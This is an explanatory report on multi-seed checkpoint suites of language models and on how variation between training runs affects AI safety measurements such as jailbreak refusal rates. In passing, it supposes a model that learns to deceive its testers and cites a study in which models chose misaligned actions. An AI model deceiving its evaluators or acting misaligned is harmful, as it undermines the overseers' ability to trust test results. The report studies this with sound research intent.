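# Releasing multi-seed checkpoint suites for AI safety research

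## Seeds, checkpoints and the suites released so far

A multi-seed checkpoint suite is a published set of language models that a developer has trained several times with the same recipe but different random seeds, saving copies of the weights (checkpoints) at many points in each run. The recipe is everything the developer chooses deliberately, such as the architecture, training text and settings. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training. Outside researchers can use the suite to study how a model's behavior and internal structure change during training (its training dynamics) and to check whether the same changes recur in runs with different seeds.

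The first multi-seed checkpoint suites appeared in 2021. Their makers mostly wanted more reliable benchmark results and a way to study how models learn, but the suites are also relevant to AI safety. Evidence that a model refuses one kind of harmful request but not another, or that it can recite a passage from its training text, usually comes from a single training run. Another run of the same recipe might have given a different result, and researchers can't tell without doing one. AI labs rarely publish repeat runs. Whether they should publish more, or whether research funders should pay for repeat runs instead, depends on how much researchers have learned from the existing suites and whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

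### How training works

A language model is a large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a model's size is the number of weights it has. The weights start out random, and these starting values are called the model's initialization. A model in this state predicts nothing useful. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), for example, used starting weights drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tails cut off.

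Pretraining, the first and longest stage, changes the weights a little at a time. The developer cuts a large collection of text into sequences of fixed length and feeds them to the model in batches. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per training step. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and the average loss over the batch measures how badly the model is predicting.

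The update then follows from calculus. Write θₖ for all the weights at step k, and gₖ for the direction in which the loss on batch number k rises fastest. The new weights are

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ gₖ

where ηₖ, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far the weights move. (Developers normally use a refinement called Adam, which adjusts each weight's move with a running record of earlier ones.) The next batch comes in and the same thing happens again. The Pythia models went through 143,000 such steps and about 300 billion tokens. The model at the end of pretraining is the base model.

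A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps. The spacing of checkpoints matters as well as their number, because a lot happens early in training. Biderman and colleagues saved the initial weights, then checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to the end. This gave 154 checkpoints per run, eleven of them before step 1,000.

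A base model continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training is the set of later, shorter stages that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a fairly standard two-stage version. They first trained each base model to imitate good replies, using a mixture of 866,138 examples that included refusals. They then trained it to favor the better reply in each of 378,301 pairs. The developers of the pretraining suites described below all stopped at the base model, so a safety researcher who wants to study refusal in those models has to post-train them first.

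### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Software produces random-looking numbers by running a fixed calculation from a starting value called the seed. Any whole number can be a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers in the same order.

In pretraining, the seed normally determines the initialization (θ₀ in the notation above) and the data order, which is the sequence in which the batches arrive. Chang and colleagues confirmed that it determines the initialization in published runs with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. For each run, they found a seed that reproduced the starting weights exactly. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Chang and colleagues turned it off, which left the seed as the only source of randomness they controlled.

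"Data order" is a slight simplification for some suites. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "batch composition" because their software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences. A new seed therefore produces different sequences, with documents cut and joined at different places, rather than just reordering the same sequences. To find out when a particular passage appeared in a training run, researchers need to use that run's packed data.

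Most suites change initialization and data order together, so a difference between two runs could come from either. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind Pythia, tried to separate the two effects in its *PolyPythias* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The collection includes six extra 160M runs, three meant to differ from the original run only in data order and three only in initialization. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the weights of the three initialization runs had reverted to those of the original run by step 1.

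The seed does not control hardware and software effects. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Computer arithmetic rounds after every addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. These differences hardly matter in ordinary use, but they grow during training because each step builds on the one before.

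Chang and colleagues measured how soon identical training runs diverge by starting three 1B runs from the same weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After the first update, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs, though the overall difference was only two or three parts in a million. By step 100 the overall difference was about 2 percent, and it was nearly as large between two runs on the same machine as between runs on different machines of the same type. The researchers suspect that the backward calculation through the model's attention layers is the cause, but their test did not isolate it.

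Two training runs with the same code, data and seed can produce different models unless special measures make the arithmetic repeatable. Without those measures, other people can study a particular model only if the developer releases its saved weights.

### The suites

The MultiBERTs, from Google Research, include more training runs of a single recipe than any other suite. BERT is an older kind of language model that doesn't write text but fills in missing words in a passage, using the context on both sides. By 2021 it had featured in thousands of papers, most of which relied on the same few published checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues wanted to know which findings held for the training procedure in general and which were specific to those checkpoints. They trained BERT-Base, the smaller standard version with roughly 110 million parameters, 25 times on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books,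 changing both the initialization and the data order.

Each run lasted two million steps. For 20 of the 25 runs, only the finished model is public. For the other five, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, taken every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. The release totals 165 checkpoints and about 68 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop. The first checkpoint after initialization is at step 20,000, so the suite doesn't capture the fast early phase of learning.

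In the same year, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models did something similar for models that generate text (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Its Mistral project, which is unrelated to the French AI company, trained copies of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had published in 2019. There were five runs of GPT-2 Small (124M) and five of GPT-2 Medium (355M), each with its own seed. All ten trained for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The team saved 610 checkpoints per run, far more than any later multi-seed suite has.

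The full set took up 22 terabytes. At first the group put only a small part of it online and offered to send the rest another way, possibly by posting hard drives. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page later listed a separate Hugging Face entry for each run, with the checkpoints stored as branches. The group also published its training logs, including those of failed runs. These are probably useful, because training was difficult. Several early runs crashed when numbers inside the attention layers grew too large for the 16-bit format that stored them, and the team suspected that many of the runs that finished had "structural flaws". A suite that contains only the smooth runs would make repeat runs look more alike than they are.

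Pythia is the best known of these releases, though it is not a multi-seed suite. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70M to 12B, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and then trained all eight again on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Each of the 16 runs therefore has a different combination of size and data. All the models trained on a given version of the Pile read the same text in the same order, and a published tool rebuilds the exact contents of every batch, so a researcher can look up what a model had read by a given checkpoint. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model. In earlier public families, Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family.

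PolyPythias added the missing seeds, with nine more runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) trained by a team that overlapped with the original one. Counting the original run, there are now ten runs per size and fifty in all. The new runs use the same settings and checkpoint schedule as the old ones, train on the version of the Pile that still contains duplicates, and add about 7,000 checkpoints. EleutherAI also released the shuffled text for each seed, so the repeat runs keep Pythia's main advantage, which is a public record of what each model was trained on and in what order. The suite stops at 410M because the team preferred more seeds and checkpoints to larger models. That seems sensible for studying variation between runs, but it leaves the upper half of the Pythia range, from 1B to 12B, without repeats.

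The largest release, DataDecide, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, and had a different purpose. Developers often choose their training text by trying out candidates on small models, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tests how often this picks the right text for a bigger model. The suite covers 25 corpora, some well-known public collections and others filtered or mixed versions of those, and 14 model sizes from 4M to 1B parameters (listed on Ai2's *DataDecide c4 4M* page). With three seeds for each combination of corpus and size, it has 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints, or about 30 per run.

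Not all of those runs finished. All three seeds at 1B trained on the full 100 billion tokens. At every other size, the second and third seeds stopped "after 25% of the target compute budget", where the target is the 1B model's budget rather than the smaller model's own. Chang and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 1B budget is about 3 times the compute a 300M run needs and about 13 times what a 150M run needs. At both of these sizes, every seed of every corpus has a checkpoint at about 98 percent of the normal schedule.

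Some runs continued well past the end of their schedule. One 150M run reached step 351,260, although its schedule ends at step 38,157. An overlong run may have had a different learning rate at any given step, which would make it an imperfect repeat. Chang and colleagues could not check this because Ai2 did not publish the optimizer's records with the weights. The real shortfall is probably at 750M, just below the largest size, where a rough calculation from the nominal sizes suggests that the second and third seeds stopped around the middle of their schedule.

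| Suite | Released by | Sizes | Runs per recipe | Checkpoints per run | Training text | Published with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base, about 110M | 25 | 28 intermediate for 5 runs; final only for 20 | Books, English Wikipedia | Statistical software |
| Mistral GPT-2 (2021) | Stanford CRFM | 124M, 355M | 5 | 610 | OpenWebText | Training code, logs, failed runs |
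| Pythia (2023) | Biderman and colleagues | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | 1 | 154 | The Pile, with and without duplicates | Code, tool that rebuilds each batch |
| PolyPythias (2025) | van der Wal and colleagues | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10, counting the original | 154 | The Pile, with duplicates | Shuffled text for each seed |
| DataDecide (2025) | Magnusson and colleagues | 14 sizes, 4M to 1B | 3, not all complete below 1B | About 30 on average | 25 corpora | All corpora, evaluation results |

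The most useful addition for safety research in 2026 builds on DataDecide. Chang and colleagues took the three 1B base models from each of the 25 corpora and gave each model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order the second time. This produced 150 models that have learned to refuse, with the pretraining corpus, the pretraining run and the post-training run each varied separately. They did the same for one corpus at 150M and 300M. The weights are public, as are labels recording how often each model refused each test prompt.

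### Many checkpoints of one run

Open models larger than these also have plenty of checkpoints. Ai2 released a long series of them for its flagship models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) lists public checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3 training, from step 10,000 to step 1,413,814 for the 7B version and from step 15,000 to step 656,000 for the 32B version. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the first stage of the 7B model covered 5.93 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as a Pythia model was trained on. The same study used four checkpoints of SmolLM2, a 1.7B model from Hugging Face, the last of them at 10.75 trillion tokens. LLM360, a project devoted to fully open models, published about 360 checkpoints of its 7B model Amber.

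All of these are single runs. A release is like a grid, with a row for each run of a recipe and a column for each saved step. Olmo 3 at 32B is one long row. The MultiBERTs are 25 rows, 20 of which have an entry only in the last column. PolyPythias is five complete grids, one per model size, each with 10 rows and 154 columns. Reading along a row shows when something happened in one model's training. Reading down a column can show whether it happens at that point in other runs too, which extra checkpoints from a single run can't show.

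Releasing models trained with many recipes does not make up for a lack of repeat seeds either. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of models from 0.13B to 1.7B, trained on eight datasets for up to a trillion tokens. It exceeds DataDecide in both model size and length of training. But the announcement describes no repeat seeds, so a difference between two of these models could come from the dataset or from random variation between runs.

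*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked the last layer of the Pythia models, which turns a model's internal state into scores for the next token. In the 160M, 1B and 6.9B models, this layer reorganized most sharply between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints made it possible to date the change this precisely. In OLMo 2 7B, the change peaked at a similar stage, 1 to 3 percent of the way through, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

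The agreement across three sizes of Pythia is good evidence that model size does not determine the timing. It is weaker evidence that the timing is general, because the Pythia models share a data order and a learning-rate schedule, whose warmup ends inside the window. If something in the first thousand batches of the Pile caused the change, all three models would show it at the same time. PolyPythias makes it possible to test this at 160M, with ten models trained on the data in ten different orders. For the 6.9B model, the only other run used deduplicated text, which is a different training set.

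### Above 1 billion parameters

A search of 2026 releases found no public multi-seed suite above 1 billion parameters, from a commercial lab or anyone else. The search may have missed one, but the researchers with the most reason to want such a suite seem to be working without it. Chang and colleagues, writing in late October 2026, stopped at 1B because they needed several complete runs of one recipe, and DataDecide supplied them at that size. Google's 2021 release is still the only clear example of a multi-seed suite from a company, and its models cannot write sentences.

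Researchers have also repeated larger training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds for each of two training methods at 3B, to check that its main comparison did not depend on one lucky run. In 2024 Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models based on the design of Meta's Llama 2, for 210 billion tokens each, with different initializations, and analyzed 21 intermediate checkpoints. This would have been by far the largest suite of its kind, but the checkpoints were still not public when van der Wal and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025.

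## The statistical argument: what one run can and cannot show

Sellam and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why repeat runs matter. A researcher tests one BERT model for gender bias and gets a score of 0.35. A treatment that should reduce the bias lowers the same model's score to 0.25. Hoping to reduce it further, the researcher trains a new model from scratch, applying the treatment from the first step, and it scores 0.30. With only one run of each kind, the researcher can't tell whether the treatment works less well when applied from the start or whether the new model would have been more biased than the first if neither had been treated.

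A claim about a training recipe covers every model the recipe could have produced, and a single run is a sample of one. Asking that model ten thousand questions instead of one thousand measures it more precisely, but doesn't show how the recipe's models score on average, just as weighing one person repeatedly doesn't show the average weight of a population.

### What a score is made of

It helps to write a model's score as a sum:

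score = recipe average + run effect + post-training effect + measurement noise

The recipe average is the mean score of all the models the recipe could produce. The run effect is how far this pretraining run is from that average. The post-training effect is the further shift due to chance in post-training, such as the order of the examples. Measurement noise is the difference between the model's score on the actual test and the score the same weights would get on an infinitely long one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides this noise into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness in each sampled answer.

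A longer test reduces measurement noise, but it leaves most of the run effect unchanged because every answer comes from the same weights. The small part it does reduce comes from a run being unusually good or bad at particular questions, which averages out over more questions. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, has a separate term for this part in its formulas.

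A competition entry shows how relying on one seed can mislead. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7B model (trained it further for one task) on four amounts of data, all with seed 42. On a 1,000-item test, a score on which lower is better fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew, and one of the steps was statistically significant over the test items. The team then repeated all four with three new seeds. The averages were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407, so the improvement had been an accident of seed 42. The significance test covered only whether the same fine-tuned models would differ again on new questions, and they probably would have.

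Chang and colleagues measured the size of each term for a safety test. Their score was the percentage of responses to jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) that were not refusals. Across their 150 models, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs of a recipe, 2.1 between post-trainings of a run, and 0.15 from sampling noise in the answers. Eliminating the sampling noise would reduce the error in using one model's score to estimate its recipe's average by less than 0.01 points.

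These proportions won't hold for every test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model to reason in Greek and found that the seed affected accuracy more than any change of data or recipe it tested. But the models from all three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek, at nearly the same length. In the MultiBERTs, models from different pretraining seeds agreed on most ordinary test items, while their accuracy on deliberately misleading sentences spanned nearly 20 points. Safety tests also rely heavily on unusual inputs, so a recipe with stable benchmark scores may not have stable safety scores.

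### Resampling runs as well as questions

The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, handles several sources of chance at once. It starts from a grid of results with a row for each test item and a column for each run.

1. Draw runs at random from the grid until there are as many as in the original. The same run can come up more than once, so some appear twice or more and others not at all.
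2. Draw test items in the same way.
3. Score each of the drawn runs on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat the whole thing many times, say 1,000.

The spread of the 1,000 averages approximates the uncertainty in the original average. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuned models, the method averages over them within each drawn run.

To compare two treatments, the researcher computes the difference between them in every round. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the opposite sign from the one predicted. If both treatments started from the same pretrained models, the comparison is paired. Each round uses the same drawn runs for both treatments, so a run with unusually high bias counts equally on each side. If the treatments have separate runs, each round draws them separately. When one side has only a single model, such as the original BERT,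 the method gives an interval for the suite's average. The researcher can see where the single model falls relative to that interval, but not how much results vary across runs of that model's own training recipe.

One experiment measured gender bias in the 25 MultiBERTs by testing which person each model links a pronoun to in sentences about 60 occupations. The score is the correlation between a model's bias and the actual gender balance of those occupations, and it ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 across the models. Training each model a little longer on text with randomly swapped pronouns lowered the average score from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 in a paired comparison). Two of the untreated runs, each with the last training stage repeated 25 times, averaged 0.368 and 0.571. That gap is larger than the treatment's average effect, so comparing one treated run with a different untreated run could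 easily have suggested that the treatment increased bias.

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from scratch. These averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the models that got the treatment late. Resampling only the runs gives p = 0.005 for this difference, resampling only the occupations gives p = 0.053, and resampling both gives p = 0.132. So the original question is unresolved even with 50 models, though a researcher who ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear result.

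The method works poorly with few runs. With three, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and it underestimates the between-run variance by a third on average. DataDecide has only three seeds per recipe, so it is better to estimate the seed variance from all 25 recipes together, as Chang and colleagues did.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Write R for the standard deviation between runs and P for the standard deviation between post-trainings of one run. With n runs of a recipe and m post-trainings of each, the standard error of the recipe's average is

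SE = √(R²/n + P²/(nm))

P here includes the small sampling noise. For one model, Chang and colleagues put the error from one run with one post-training at 3.44 points. With one post-training per run, three runs reduce the error to 3.44/√3 = 1.99 points, and 12 runs reduce it to about 1 point. Repeating only the post-training helps less. Four post-trainings of one run leave an error of 2.93 points, while two runs with one post-training each leave 2.43.

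Most research compares two recipes, and then both averages are uncertain. Their variances add, so with n runs on each side the standard error of the difference is

√(3.44²/n + 3.44²/n) = 3.44 × √(2/n)

With one run each, that is 4.86 points, more than the 3.5-point spread between the recipes. When Chang and colleagues took one model from each of two recipes, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time.

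The number of runs needed for a given difference follows from this. By the usual standard, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of experiments to clear that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. For a true difference of 3 points:

3 = 2.80 × 3.44 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.80 × 3.44 / 3)² ≈ 20.6

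That means 21 runs of each recipe.

| Runs per recipe | Standard error of one recipe's average | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a 3-point difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 9% | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.81 | 19% | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 50% | 4.3 points |
| 21 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 81% | 3.0 points |

The figure of 21 runs is rough, because the 95 percent interval around 3.44 is 2.96 to 3.88, which gives 16 to 27 runs. On harmless prompts, where the worry is that models refuse too much, a single model's error is 4.51 points, and the same calculation gives 36 runs. The calculation also assumes that the seed variance is known, so a team that has to estimate it from a few runs of its own will need more runs. Of the existing suites, only the MultiBERTs have more than 21 runs of a recipe, and those models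 can't write an answer to a jailbreak prompt.

Large effects need far fewer runs to detect. By this formula, a 5-point difference takes 8 runs per recipe, and a 10-point difference takes 2. Pairing also helps when two safety-training methods can start from the same base models. If the run effect is about equal under both methods, it drops out of the difference. Only the 2.1-point post-training variation is left, and about 8 shared base models are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The methods have to start from the same weights; using the same seed number for two pretraining runs is not enough, because the runs drift apart.

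### Rare outcomes

A safety researcher may care more about something that happens in only a few runs than about averages, which are easier to estimate. For example, a run may go wrong late in training or develop a behavior the others lack. If a fraction p of runs turn out this way, the chance of seeing at least one among n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one run in five is an outlier, that chance is 49 percent with three seeds and 89 percent with ten. The fifty PolyPythias runs include two outliers.

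If none of a suite's n runs fails, the true failure rate can still be high. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest rate consistent with that result is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. That limit is 63 percent for three runs and about 26 percent for ten, and it would be 11 percent for the 25 MultiBERTs. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 runs, which nobody is going to pay for at any interesting model size. These limits hold only if the developer publishes the failed runs along with the good ones.

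If one model learns to deceive its testers, that single run proves that its training recipe can produce such a model. Repeated runs are needed only to estimate how often this happens.

### Auditing one model and testing a recipe

A company deploys one set of weights. If those weights are easier to jailbreak than the recipe's average, users face that higher risk, and an auditor wants to measure it. The run effect and the post-training effect are part of what the auditor is measuring, and only measurement noise counts as error. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on more prompts and better attacks, and a multi-seed suite would add nothing. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, makes the same distinction. It reports the spread between training seeds for claims about the method, and only the spread between repeated samples for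 claims about a single checkpoint. The two spreads differed by a factor of about fifty.

This is a good argument, and it covers much of the safety testing that labs do before a release, but it stops applying once the weights change. A new post-training of the same base model keeps the run effect and resamples the rest, while a new pretraining run resamples everything. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new run on the same data may need its own red-teaming (testing by people who try to make the model misbehave). There is also no model to audit before training starts, so a developer choosing between two ways of filtering the data for the next model has only evidence about recipes to go on.

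Many topics in safety come up in both forms:

| Topic | Question about one model | Question about a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Which attacks get past this model's refusals? | Does this safety training make models harder to jailbreak? |
| Dangerous knowledge | Can this model help someone grow a dangerous virus? | Does removing virology papers from the training text keep models ignorant? |
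| Memorization | Can this model recite a certain person's medical record? | How often must a passage appear before models memorize it? |
| Lie detection | Does a detector built on this model's internal state catch its lies? | Will the same method work on the next model? |

Claims about a single model are easy to confuse with claims about the recipe used to train it. "This model resists attacks" is an audit result, but "it resists attacks because we filtered its training data" is a claim about a recipe and needs a comparison with models trained on unfiltered data. A safety case for a deployed model usually contains both kinds of claim.

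### Current practice

Researchers have long been careless with seeds, even where repeat runs took little compute. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that 24 of the 85 used a single fixed seed.

In pretraining, the main obstacle to running several seeds is cost. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes single-run results as common practice, and *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration to leave more compute for tuning. Other teams repeat training only for their smallest model. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used three seeds, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) used four, and *ReScraper* (2026) used five,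 at 400M.

This is often fine for the questions in these papers. In the shared-memory paper, the standard deviation of perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between seeds was at most 0.08, while the main differences between designs were 0.40 to 1.05. In *ReScraper*, which compares ways of cleaning web text, the worst of five runs on one corpus beat the best of five on the other. Prediction error is an average over a huge number of tokens and barely varies between runs. Jailbreak scores vary a lot more, and a check at the smallest size doesn't show how much they would vary at the largest.

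*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints of a single run, as a substitute that takes less compute than training multiple seeds. This is useful for judging whether a benchmark is too noisy to be worth reporting. But it could badly misestimate seed variance, because all those checkpoints share one run effect, so their scores can stay steady even when the run is 5 points away from its recipe's average.

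A few teams do repeat larger runs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, average their main results over seeds at sizes from 360M to 3.1B. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three seeds for its main designs on web text, at sizes up to 7B, and treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* repeats seeds for only one comparison, at 3B, and runs every other configuration once, including those at 7B.

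Most safety studies at this scale have not repeated training with different seeds. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data makes 6.9B models resistant to tampering. The claim is about a training recipe, but the error bars on the attack results come from repeating the attacks on the same models, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

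*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also at 6.9B, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on these documents chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained without them. The error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt. The team could not afford to repeat the training with other seeds, but cites evidence that training dynamics are fairly stable across seeds.

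If 6.9B runs vary about as much on that test as Chang and colleagues' 1B models do on jailbreaks, the 25-point gap is five times the standard error of the difference between two single runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But variation between runs could easily explain the smaller differences in the same paper. The models with the extra documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on general benchmarks, and misalignment was 13.2 percent when the documents were added throughout pretraining, compared with 15.2 percent when they were added only at the end.

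## Training dynamics: what repeats across seeds

Most studies of whether a behavior appears in all runs, or at the same step in different runs, use released checkpoints and involve no new training.

### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the fifty PolyPythias runs on eight benchmarks at points throughout training. At each size, average accuracy was nearly the same for every seed, apart from two runs at 410M. To find out whether runs with similar scores also gave the same answers, they compared each new run with the original one using Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by luck:

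κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

On two sets of school science questions, κ reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four options per question and answers spread evenly over them, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer on only 62.5 percent of questions, even if their scores are almost the same.

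Accuracy was only starting to rise above chance at step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were picking the same wrong default answer. The early peak in agreement therefore doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things. The researchers also compared each checkpoint with the final model of its own run. At step 1,000 that κ was only about 0.5, lower than the agreement between different seeds at the same step.

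### Two learning phases

In the same study, Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers (probes) to predict the answers to seven linguistic tasks, such as telling nouns from verbs or recognizing names, from a model's internal state. The probes began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly leveled off by step 10,000. The researchers call this period the initial learning phase. In the "critical" phase, from step 10,000 to step 100,000, the internal state changes more slowly and each model settles on its final answers.

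These boundaries are rough. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the critical phase, but it also reports that accuracy dropped during that phase at every size except 410M, most of all in the smallest models. The order of events does hold across seeds and sizes. Runs of the same size acquire basic linguistic information at about the same time, and only later settle on the answers on which they end up disagreeing.

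### Training maps and the two outlier runs

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, using the four benchmarks on which all models beat chance. Of the fifty runs, only these two qualified, and only these two had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Such runs do happen at this size, but two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

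To see how the bad runs differed from the others, the team drew up a "training map" for each run:

1. For every checkpoint, compute summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and how much they vary.
2. Rescale each statistic across the seeds of one model size, so that all of them count on the same scale.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model to the results. This is a statistical model which assumes that each observation comes from one of a few unobserved states, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The team used five states, numbered 0 to 4.
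4. Label every checkpoint with its most likely state. The sequence of labels is the run's training map.

Normal runs passed through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The outlier runs reached state 2 early, skipped state 3 and jumped to state 4, then fell back to an earlier state as their accuracy collapsed.

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
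| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without the outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The table gives the average training step of each change of state and its standard deviation across seeds. Up to 160M, runs of the same size changed state within a few thousand steps of one another. At 410M the timing varied far more, even among the eight normal runs, and van der Wal and colleagues don't explain why. The two bad runs may have distorted the fit, so that the states partly describe those runs. A more worrying possibility is that timing becomes less regular as models get larger, but five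 sizes are too few to tell.

The team then tried to predict a run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. A linear regression explained 99 percent of the variance at 410M but only 3 percent at 160M, and the figures for the three smaller sizes fell in between. The 99 percent is less impressive than it sounds because there were only ten runs to fit and two of them were extreme, so a good fit mainly required separating the failures from the rest.

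The forecast also comes too late to be of much use. It became reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when 84 percent of the computing budget has been used. The weights of the bad runs left the normal trajectory long before their scores fell, so an earlier warning may be possible, but this method did not provide one. The method also needs sibling runs for comparison, which a lab training a single large model does not have.

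### When runs converge and when they drift apart

Benchmark answers are a coarse way to compare two models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full list of next-token probabilities instead. If p and q are the probabilities that two runs give to each possible next token w after the same text, their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

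KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two runs predict exactly the same thing and grows as they differ. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in text held out from the Pile, using five PolyPythias seeds at each of the five sizes. They found four phases:

- **Up to step 16:** All the runs give nearly equal probability to every token, so they agree without having learned anything.
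- **Steps 16 to 256:** The runs rapidly become more alike. They are learning how common each word is, and they largely ignore the context.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000:** The runs drift apart sharply as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
- **After step 2,000:** The runs slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they were at the start.

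The loss falls through all four phases, so the runs get better at predicting text even while they diverge from one another. A developer who watches only the loss would miss this divergence between steps 256 and 2,000.

Late in training, runs agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they finish further apart than they started. Names of pathogens, chemicals and software flaws are mostly rare, so the average agreement in a suite probably overstates how similar its runs are on hazardous topics.

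Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the models to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also tried the MultiBERTs, but those lack the early checkpoints needed to see the first two phases. Single-run releases can have the same gap. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues found that the Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms within their first 100 million tokens, or about 50 steps. Olmo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but its public checkpoints start too late to show the onset.

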